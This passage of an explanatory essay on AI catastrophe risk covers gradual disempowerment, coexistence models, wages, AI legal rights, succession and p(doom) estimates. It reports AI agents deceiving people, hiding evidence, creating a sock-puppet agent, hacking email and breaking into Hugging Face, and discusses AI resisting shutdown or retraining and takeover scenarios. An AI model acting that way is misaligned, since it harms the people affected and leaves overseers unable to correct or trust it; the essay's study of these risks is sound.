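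If AI systems were truly aligned with their users, they could warn people who were becoming too dependent. They might also represent people in settings where humans can no longer keep up. Kulveit and colleagues list such "AI delegates" among their possible remedies. The delegates would argue for a person's interests while matching the speed of other AI systems. A delegate could read a whole bill for someone with no time to read any of it. Millions of delegates could also negotiate with one another easily, which might help people make agreements they could never have organised themselves.

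A warning helps only people who are free to act on it. An honest adviser could tell Aguirre's chief executive that she was losing control of the company, and she might still carry on because the alternative was bankruptcy. Similarly, a delegate could make the best possible case for people who had nothing to bargain with, and a government that had no need to listen could ignore it. Delegates would therefore be most useful while people could still withhold their work and their votes still counted.

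Users may not want such warnings, either. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also tested a model that scores answers for use in training and was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. Training assistants to please users in the short term may lead them to encourage dependence, as it has led them to flatter users.

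In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz writes that he knows of no good solution to gradual disempowerment, and that every known option seems horrible, especially to anyone who rejects collective control over the future on principle. The problem is hard because no individual or company can solve it by behaving well, so any solution would restrict what others may do with AI.

### When would it be too late?

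Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would need influence to reverse it. When it became irreversible would depend on why people had come to rely on AI.

| Reason for dependence | How people could regain control | When it would be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Retrain people | Nobody can teach the skill or check the work |
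| Pressure from rivals | Agree with rivals to take decisions back | The organisations that gain from AI can block any agreement |
| Essential infrastructure | Build a substitute, then switch over | People can't build the substitute without the same AI, or can't survive until it is ready |

Infrastructure is the clearest test case. Suppose that AI runs a city's food deliveries, that the shops hold enough food for three days, and that people would need three months to learn to run the deliveries themselves. The city can't switch the AI off immediately without running out of food, but it can end its dependence by training people while the AI keeps working. It loses this option if the AI resists, or if nobody understands the system well enough to replace it. Christiano describes a similar point, at which people could not recover if many automated systems failed together.

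Long before that, people could lose the political ability to turn back. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to replace them. Nearly all of those "doing anything in the world" would be AI systems that did not want to go back.

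By either test, people have not yet reached the point of no return. Human staff still run the power stations, courts and armies that a government would need to restrict AI. A hospital or ministry could check how dependent it had become by working without AI for a day each month, much as the navy teaches officers to manage without GPS. This would take time and money, and competitors who skipped it would have a slight advantage until something went wrong.

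## Could people and more capable AI live together?

Even if people could still manage without AI, they might share the world with systems far more capable than they are. Those systems would be stronger rivals, but a stronger rival does not always wipe out a weaker one. Lions steal food from leopards and sometimes kill their cubs, yet the two species have long lived in the same places. The second species argument therefore needs a reason to think that people would lose nearly everything, rather than just get less.

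### When a weaker competitor survives

In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently worked out what happens when two species compete for the same resource. LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* gives the growth rate per individual as

species 1: r₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

species 2: r₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)

N is the size of each population, and r is how fast it grows when it has plenty of room. K is each species' carrying capacity, the largest population that could live there without the other species. The coefficient a₁₂ is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, relative to that of one more member of species 1. If a₁₂ is 2, each member of species 2 limits the growth of species 1 as much as two more members of species 1 would.

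The species coexist if each can recover from very low numbers while the other is at its capacity. A rare species recovers only if its own capacity exceeds the other's capacity multiplied by the other's effect on it. Coexistence therefore requires both K₁ > a₁₂K₂ and K₂ > a₂₁K₁.

Suppose the smaller species has a capacity of 100 and the larger a capacity of 1,000, and the smaller's effect on the larger is 0.5. The larger species is safe, because 1,000 is far more than 0.5 × 100. Whether the smaller species survives depends on the larger's effect on it.

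| Effect of the larger on the smaller | Effect × 1,000 | Smaller population | Larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 51 | 974 |
| 0.09 | 90 | 10 | 995 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

The smaller species survives if the effect is below 0.1. But if the larger species' capacity grows to 2,000, even an effect of 0.05 becomes fatal, although each of its members does no more harm than before. If AI systems kept multiplying, each would have to take less and less from people to leave them the same amount of room.

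Real cases are more complicated than the model. Britain's red squirrels are declining rapidly as grey squirrels spread, but a virus plays a significant part in the replacement, according to the University of Sheffield's *Interacting populations 1*. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) reports that ecologists still dispute whether introduced species can displace native ones by competition alone.

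Several of the model's assumptions also fail for people and AI. The University of Houston's *Lecture 11* explains that the model treats growth rates, capacities and competitive effects as constant, and all members of a species as identical. But AI's capacity grows whenever somebody builds a data centre, and its effect on people changes with every new system. People also decide how many AI systems to run, whereas red squirrels can't control the number of grey ones. The model doesn't include planned attacks, which *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) tries to address by adding deliberate clashes. It also leaves out any benefit one species might bring the other, whereas an AI that discovered new medicines would help people live longer. Finally, the equations track only population sizes, so they can't show whether eight billion surviving people would have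 any control over their future.

### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Species with conflicting interests often coexist without one exterminating the other. They may benefit each other (mutualism), keep out of each other's way (conflict avoidance) or ignore each other (indifference). Some optimists expect the same of people and AI, even if AI has goals that people dislike. They argue that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as attack, so ability alone is no reason to expect an attack.

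The record of people living peacefully alongside other species is less encouraging than it looks. Most of the species that people leave alone, such as those of the deep sea, live where people want very little. The large land mammals that died out lived where people hunted and farmed. People's position with AI is more like that of the mammals, because people occupy land and use electricity that AI might want.

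Mutualism can work even between a predator and its possible prey. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among them, although the wolves could easily take their young. The wolves hunt rodents there and leave the young monkeys alone. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them because they pollinate crops. AI might likewise look after people if it needed their work or institutions.

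Bees would be less safe if people found a cheaper way to pollinate crops. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people will similarly lose their leverage over AI as its abilities grow. The relationship would then stay good for people only while AI remained sufficiently aligned with them and someone reliably punished any AI that was not. A more hopeful paper, *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), notes that AI also depends on people for things such as training data. It proves, for a simplified version of its model, that strengthening the mutually helpful ties between people and AI never leaves either side worse off. But the proof assumes that those ties exist, and pessimists doubt that they would last.

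*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how long such ties might last. It starts from Butler's suggestion that machines will treat people kindly because they need them. In the paper's model, an AI system can devote a share *c* of its resources to helping people or use everything to make more copies of itself. Helping slows the growth of a family of related systems in normal times. But occasionally a failure, such as a fault in shared software, hits the whole family at once. People would rather repair systems that have helped them, so helping works like insurance against these failures.

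If people always recognise which systems helped, the family that grows fastest in the long run devotes this share of its activity to helping:

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and release, and *h* is AI's ability to repair itself divided by people's ability to repair it. Suppose failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping people uses 10% of a system's resources. If AI can't repair itself at all, 20% of its activity helps people. If it is a tenth as good as people at repairing itself, that share falls to about 10%, and if it is about a fifth as good, to zero. At that point, AI could still be getting most of its repairs from people but have no incentive to help them.

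People also have to judge AI systems accurately. With the same figures and no self-repair, helping benefits a system only if people can tell helpful systems from selfish ones more than about 86% of the time. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they checked, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. Forcing AI to help is only a temporary solution. If helping puts a system at a 5% disadvantage and people lift the restrictions without favouring helpful systems, the number of fully helpful systems relative to selfish ones falls by about 92% within a human generation.

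Even when some helping continues, it may be too little to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao ran one simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only the timing of the failures. Humanity was safe within ten generations in 52% of the runs. Frequent early failures helped people by slowing AI's growth. When AI could not repair itself at all, it never drove people to extinction, because its own numbers collapsed once too few people were left to repair it.

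The model's most useful result is that AI can lose its reason to help people long before it stops needing them. Lo and Zhao present their results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because most of the quantities are hard to estimate. The model also leaves out the companies that choose which systems to copy, and Boudry and Friederich's case for optimism depends on those choices.

Two sides avoid conflict when each expects to lose more by fighting than by keeping away. Swimmers stay clear of jellyfish instead of trying to eradicate them, and large companies often look for new customers instead of trying to destroy a competitor. An AI that wanted energy might similarly build its own solar farms instead of fighting for the power grid. But what each side stands to lose changes as one grows stronger. People who expected AI to overtake them might try to shut it down while they still could,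 and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) compares this to the "Thucydides Trap", in which a leading power attacks a rising one before being overtaken.

An AI might be occupied with proving theorems and be as indifferent to people as people are to plankton. That would be harmless until it wanted something people depend on, as miners want the land where Grauer's gorillas live. A theorem-proving AI could always use more computers, and these would take electricity that people need, so neither side would stay indifferent to the other for long.

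### Comparative advantage and wages

Economists have a well-known reason to think people could keep trading with AI that was better than them at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 circuits or repair 10 machines, and a person can design one circuit or repair one machine. For each machine it repairs, the AI gives up 10 circuits it could have designed, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, despite being ten times slower at them.

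If the person and the AI agree to trade four circuit designs for one repair, the person gets four designs for work that would otherwise have produced one. The AI gives up four designs instead of the 10 it could have made in the time the repair would have taken it. Both are better off, and this remains true however much better the AI becomes at designing circuits.

The example assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If a company can add another AI-controlled robot for a dollar an hour, including hardware, and the robot repairs 10 machines an hour, nobody will pay more than 10 cents for a repair. A person who repairs one machine an hour can then earn at most 10 cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs but can't buy enough food with the wages.

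Matthew Barnett makes the general argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. In a standard model, a worker's wage equals the extra output from one more worker. With typical figures, this is proportional to

technology × (capital ÷ labour)^0.4

where capital means things like factories and roads. If AI workers made the supply of labour 100 times as large and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 84%. Technology would have to become about six times as productive to make up for it. If AI built 100 times as much capital too, wages would recover, but nobody can build more land. Barnett expects innovation to keep wages up for a while and then slow as it nears physical limits, leaving land and energy as the bottleneck.

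In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the survivors' labor would become more valuable. AI workers would remove this floor, since they need only electricity and hardware. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century.

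Horses are the usual precedent. They presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can use new machines to become more productive, and they can own the machines and spend the profits on things they like other people to make, such as live music. These differences could protect them. Barnett also stresses that low wages need not mean poverty, because people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. They would then depend on keeping their property and political influence, which might be hard once nobody needed their work.

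Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other party's resources. In the example, the AI gains six designs from each repair it buys. If it could use the land and energy that support the person to run another AI, it would gain 100 designs an hour. In such a case, a stronger party would trade rather than take only because of its own values or the risk of a fight.

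### Legal rights for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make trading the better choice. At present, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals only partly match those of the company that owns it, the company has an incentive to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has an incentive to resist. The police and the army would side with the company, so an AI that resisted might regard all of humanity as a threat.

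Salib and Goldstein describe the relationship between people and AI as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For people, this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The game's numbers represent how much each side values each outcome.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
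| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

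Threatening to punish AI would change little, because a misaligned AI already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would bring peace. Respecting that right would be a heavy burden on people, so AI would expect them to withdraw it. They propose giving AI rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their example of an ordinary sale, honest trade earns a trader 3, while cheating earns 5 without a court and 2 with one, so courts make honesty the better policy for both traders.

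No court could enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the victims would not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on billions of small bargains to keep the peace, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and an attack would end them all.

Whether trade can keep the peace depends on how much it is worth. Suppose future trade is worth an extra 2,500 to each side and any attack would end it. Mutual peace then earns each side 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. With these numbers, a side should stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is more than two in three. If trade were worth 20,000, a chance of just over 5%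 would be enough. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and small gains from trade would leave the original dilemma in place.

This is a serious problem if AI needs little from people. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of "moderate" power, which could harm humanity but would run a real risk in a fight. They accept that much stronger systems might have no reason to bargain. But they expect the moderate range to be wide, partly because comparative advantage could keep people useful to very capable AI. Barnett's argument about wages counts against this hope, because if a person's work is worth only pennies to AI, losing that work will not deter it from attacking. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* reaches a similar conclusion about people's leverage.

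Another objection is that rights might help AI systems become too strong to need a bargain. With rights, they could legally take several of the early steps in Karnofsky's account of a takeover, such as hiring human helpers. A defender could reply that open trade is easier to monitor than secret trade, and that an AI with property has something a court can take away. Salib and Goldstein admit that rights are "not a panacea" and see them as a foundation for imposing legal duties on AI. They also treat humanity and AI as single players, but one reckless company or one hostile AI could start a conflict that most people and most AI systems wanted to avoid.

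### AI with protective instincts

Hinton would like AI to protect people even when they have nothing to offer. Fortune (2025) reported that he proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" so that it treats people as its babies. He prefers this to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). In Toronto in spring 2026, he said developers should make AI systems "care more about us than they do about themselves", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He also thinks only such systems could protect people from rogue AI.

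The proposal has an advantage over trade, because a mother looks after a baby that can give her nothing in return. But it requires developers to solve the alignment problem first, and Entrepreneur reports that Hinton does not know how to build maternal instincts into AI. Training might instead produce an AI that is good at appearing to care. Real maternal care also has limits, since many animals abandon their young when food is short.

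Parents make decisions for their children because the children will eventually grow up and make their own. Even if Hinton's proposal succeeded, people would never outgrow an AI mother whose abilities kept increasing. One of his slides said that she should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which would presumably include letting them take risks. The robots in *With Folded Hands* protected people but didn't let them take risks.

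### Merging with machines

Altman has proposed that people merge with AI so that the two don't compete as separate species. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and says it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He wants "one team" whose members all care about one another's wellbeing.

A friendship with a chatbot leaves two parties with possibly different goals, so it does not solve the problem Altman describes. Brain implants might, but they are slow. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used one to turn a paralysed woman's attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation. An AI can read a book in seconds. In a close partnership between a person and an AI, the AI would do nearly all of the thinking, and the person might contribute little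 more than approval.

Competition would make this worse by pressuring merged people to leave more decisions to their machine parts. People who could not afford to merge, or did not want to, would also face a more capable species that included people who had merged. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans to some extent, but very little of their DNA remains.

### Would it be bad if AI replaced people?

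A few prominent researchers believe that AI will replace humanity and that people should welcome it. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that nobody is in charge of humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession is inevitable and suggests that people could regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

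His first three steps are plausible, though governments could challenge the first by agreeing to stop. The fourth is a version of the second species argument, so it has the same weaknesses, including the assumption that intelligence brings power whatever its owner wants. Even if all four were true, they would show only that succession will happen, and people could still have good reason to delay it.

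The case for welcoming succession also needs a moral argument. One argument is that preferring humans simply because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. Another argument is that every generation gives way to descendants with different values. A Roman senator might have been appalled by the modern world, but few people think he should have been able to prevent it.

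These arguments have some force against the view that only biological humans could ever matter, but they are a much weaker reason to accept whatever AI comes next. If machines have no experiences, replacing people with them would leave a universe full of activity with nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children. If they do have experiences, they might still spend the future on something worthless, such as counting grains of sand. The Roman's descendants inherited human feelings from him, but AI systems would have only whatever their training happened to give them.

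The comparison with children also leaves out the people who are alive when the succession happens. Parents usually hope that their children will outlive them, but they don't expect their children to force them out of their homes. Somebody could be happy for machines to inherit the Earth eventually and still object to a takeover in which billions of people die or lose their homes. Such a person also has a reason to wait until researchers can tell whether a machine has experiences, because if the machines that replaced people had none, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

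## How likely is catastrophe, and why do informed people disagree?

A mistake that nobody would be left to correct is worth avoiding even if it is unlikely, but how much people should give up to avoid it depends on the odds. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there has never been an AI catastrophe to count. The published figures, which AI researchers call "p(doom)", are subjective probabilities, meaning that they express how strongly somebody expects an event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people mean different things by doom. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so two people who give the same number may be worried about different events.

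### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith calculates a probability from six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how having power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The table gives his 2021 estimates and uses "advanced agents" for these systems. Each percentage assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying the percentages gives the chance that all six premises are true.

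| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build advanced agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some agents in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
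| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The second premise could fail if collections of narrow systems did the work just as well, much as Drexler proposes. Carlsmith finds the third hard to judge. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, though a system could hide its aims. Companies have reasons not to sell a dangerous system, but a careless company could release one anyway. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents first, so people would have to ignore or mishandle those warnings for damage to reach that level. On the fifth premise, he thinks a world that had suffered that much damage would be in serious trouble but might still recover.

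He asks readers not to take the total too seriously. He got totals from about 1% to about 40% using optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he raised it to more than 10%.

Someone could arrive at an increase of that size without becoming more pessimistic about alignment. Someone who thinks AI companies have confirmed the first two premises since 2021, by building capable agents and competing to sell them, can replace 65% and 80% with 100%, which raises the product from 5.1% to 9.9%.

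Other people reach very different totals from the same premises. When Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own figures, Thorstad's total was 0.00002% and Soares's was more than 77%. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding which of them is right.

### Does multiplying premises mislead?

One criticism is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises produces an estimate that is too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. If someone divides a nearly certain event into ten steps and gives each 90%, the product is only 35%. Dividing the same event into twenty steps gives 12%.

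People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, that would be good evidence that people could not control them. Someone who pictures today's world when estimating the probability of the fifth premise will probably set it too low. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a scientist might build a dangerous agent out of curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

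He tried to check for these biases by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and by rewriting it as a list of ways things could turn out well. Both versions again gave a risk of about 5%. But he had tried to keep his answers consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right.

The opposite criticism is that a list of steps towards disaster leaves out routes to safety. Carlsmith's fifth premise has to cover everything people might do after the damage, such as closing data centres, using other AI systems to fight the rogue ones, or cutting off their money. Suppose each defence has a 30% chance of working and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is 49% with two defences and 24% with four, so someone who thought of only two of the four would overestimate the danger. In practice the defences would probably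 not be independent, because an AI able to defeat one might well defeat the rest.

Carlsmith has a related doubt, because his scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI, which may have influenced him. But his total leaves out some routes to disaster, including people using obedient AI to seize power.

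### What surveys have found

Asking many people reduces the influence of any one person's mood. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023, before companies had today's agents. The 2,778 respondents, roughly 15% of those invited, had all published in leading venues.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has asked smaller groups more detailed questions. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes as a four-stage process of deliberation, included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the institute's follow-up study of people who disagreed strongly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents its newest figures, which come from a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

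| Date | Respondents | Outcome they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | The same | 3% |
| Spring 2023 | 11 sceptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Spring 2023 | 11 concerned experts | The same | 20% |
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
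| May and June 2026 | AI experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Wording made a large difference in the AI Impacts survey. Researchers who were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. A different group, asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one of the ways the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. No individual contradicted themselves, because each group answered only one version, but the inconsistency between the groups makes these medians a rough guide at best.

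The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that they had done about equally well overall, which gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figures. Both groups had thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did so that July. In any case, accuracy over three years is limited evidence of accuracy over the rest of the century.

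Expert estimates of catastrophe in the 2026 panel depend heavily on the assumed speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2050 is 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. For 2100, the estimates are 2% and 10%. Someone who accepted both medians and gave each scenario a 50% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 6%.

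These numbers are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the panel's question includes deaths from deliberate misuse but leaves out futures in which everybody survives but has no power. The survey also closed in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The panel's superforecasters were at least as ready as its experts to expect serious accidents from AI, which helps to locate the disagreement. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some panellists wrote that they expected such events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Others doubted it, which is much the same dispute as the one over Carlsmith's fifth premise.

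### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, these estimates reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

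Hubinger was worried about rapid progress and AI that improves itself. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from existing models low, but said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suggested that some of the messaging might be marketing before the companies sold shares. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

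Newport's example is a good reason not to treat an insider's confidence as proof. The suspicion that insiders' warnings are marketing is less convincing, since telling investors that nobody knows how to control the company's future product is unlikely to help sell shares. Insiders could still be sincerely wrong, because people who expect AI to be extremely powerful are more likely to take jobs building it.

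Christiano's warning carries more weight than most because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. On 9 September, he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 11% in the second and third years if the first passes safely.

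Christiano gives two main grounds. The first is the feedback loop in AI research. He thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years, and that the following six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade. The second is that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

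Christiano described one such incident in a November lecture, which Field reports. The UK's AI Security Institute had given a difficult challenge to an agent based on Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. This is strong evidence that an agent will deceive people to finish a task, but we can infer little from it about whether an agent would want power once the task was over.

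In the same lecture, Christiano spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. If he still held his September estimate, he put the chance at about 15%. That is high for a catastrophe, though many listeners would take the phrase to mean that a takeover was likely.

BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports a warning Bengio gave AFP, which didn't include a probability. He considers autonomous action like the Hugging Face break-in the central threat, because agents may become able to get past any company's security. They might also learn to persuade people to act against the common interest. In the longer term, AI might no longer need people to do things in the physical world, and one extreme possibility is that it could then destroy humanity. He stressed that a lesser disaster, such as the shutdown of a banking system, would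 still be very serious. His optimism in January was about a possible remedy, so it doesn't contradict his alarm at what companies were building in the meantime.

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to the mathematician Levent Alpöge's work with Claude, which had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. According to *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* (Kanchwala, 2026), Wang considers AI research far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects models to automate that research and improve themselves. He thinks the remaining obstacles to AI surpassing people in every field are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

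*Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling unrestricted self-improvement, or a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. He is admitting that he doesn't know how to do it, which is worrying from someone in his job, but that doesn't show that nobody could. He also gave no probability. After a backlash, he said he thought the outcome was not inevitable and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model for months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure.

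### AI as normal technology

Wang thinks the remaining problems, plumbing and experimentation, are minor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such problems will keep AI's effects gradual for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will be able to adapt to AI and stay in charge of it. A technology can be normal in this sense and still transform nearly every industry, as electricity did.

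Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that change will be slow, distinguish three processes. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations change how they work to make use of the products. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the other two. Factories had electric motors for decades before they became much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs organised around a single steam engine. They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A hospital, for example, needs evidence that a program works on its own patients, and collecting that evidence takes time however intelligent the program is.

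Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for human control on the difference between ability and power. An AI that is very good at running an electrical grid has no power over one until somebody connects it. People can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, require approval for important actions and build in ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision. They also think ordinary business practice would filter out an AI that would destroy the world to make paperclips. Such a system would have to do well in many smaller jobs before anyone gave it a factory, and it would fail at those if it misinterpreted its orders so badly.

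This view is consistent with AI's successes in mathematics in 2026, which don't show that AI will soon run hospitals. A proof needs no customers, permits or new buildings, and a computer can help check it, so mathematics is where we should expect AI to advance without being held up by other people.

But AI research also has few of these barriers. AI companies can use their own systems for research first, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them. The feedback loop could therefore produce much more capable systems while most offices were still learning to use the previous ones. The filter would also miss a system that concealed its aims, and the Hugging Face agents got into a company that had never decided to adopt them.

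In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of the *AI 2027* forecasters. Both sides agreed that if companies soon built and deployed AI able to do essentially everything people can, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether AI that capable was likely to arrive soon and how much time people would have to respond.

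Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so their estimates are mostly intuition. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and now runs AMI Labs, takes a similar view. Axios quotes him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Distrust of the numbers is reasonable, but it doesn't support a low estimate any more than a high one. A government that doesn't estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

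### Where the two sides part

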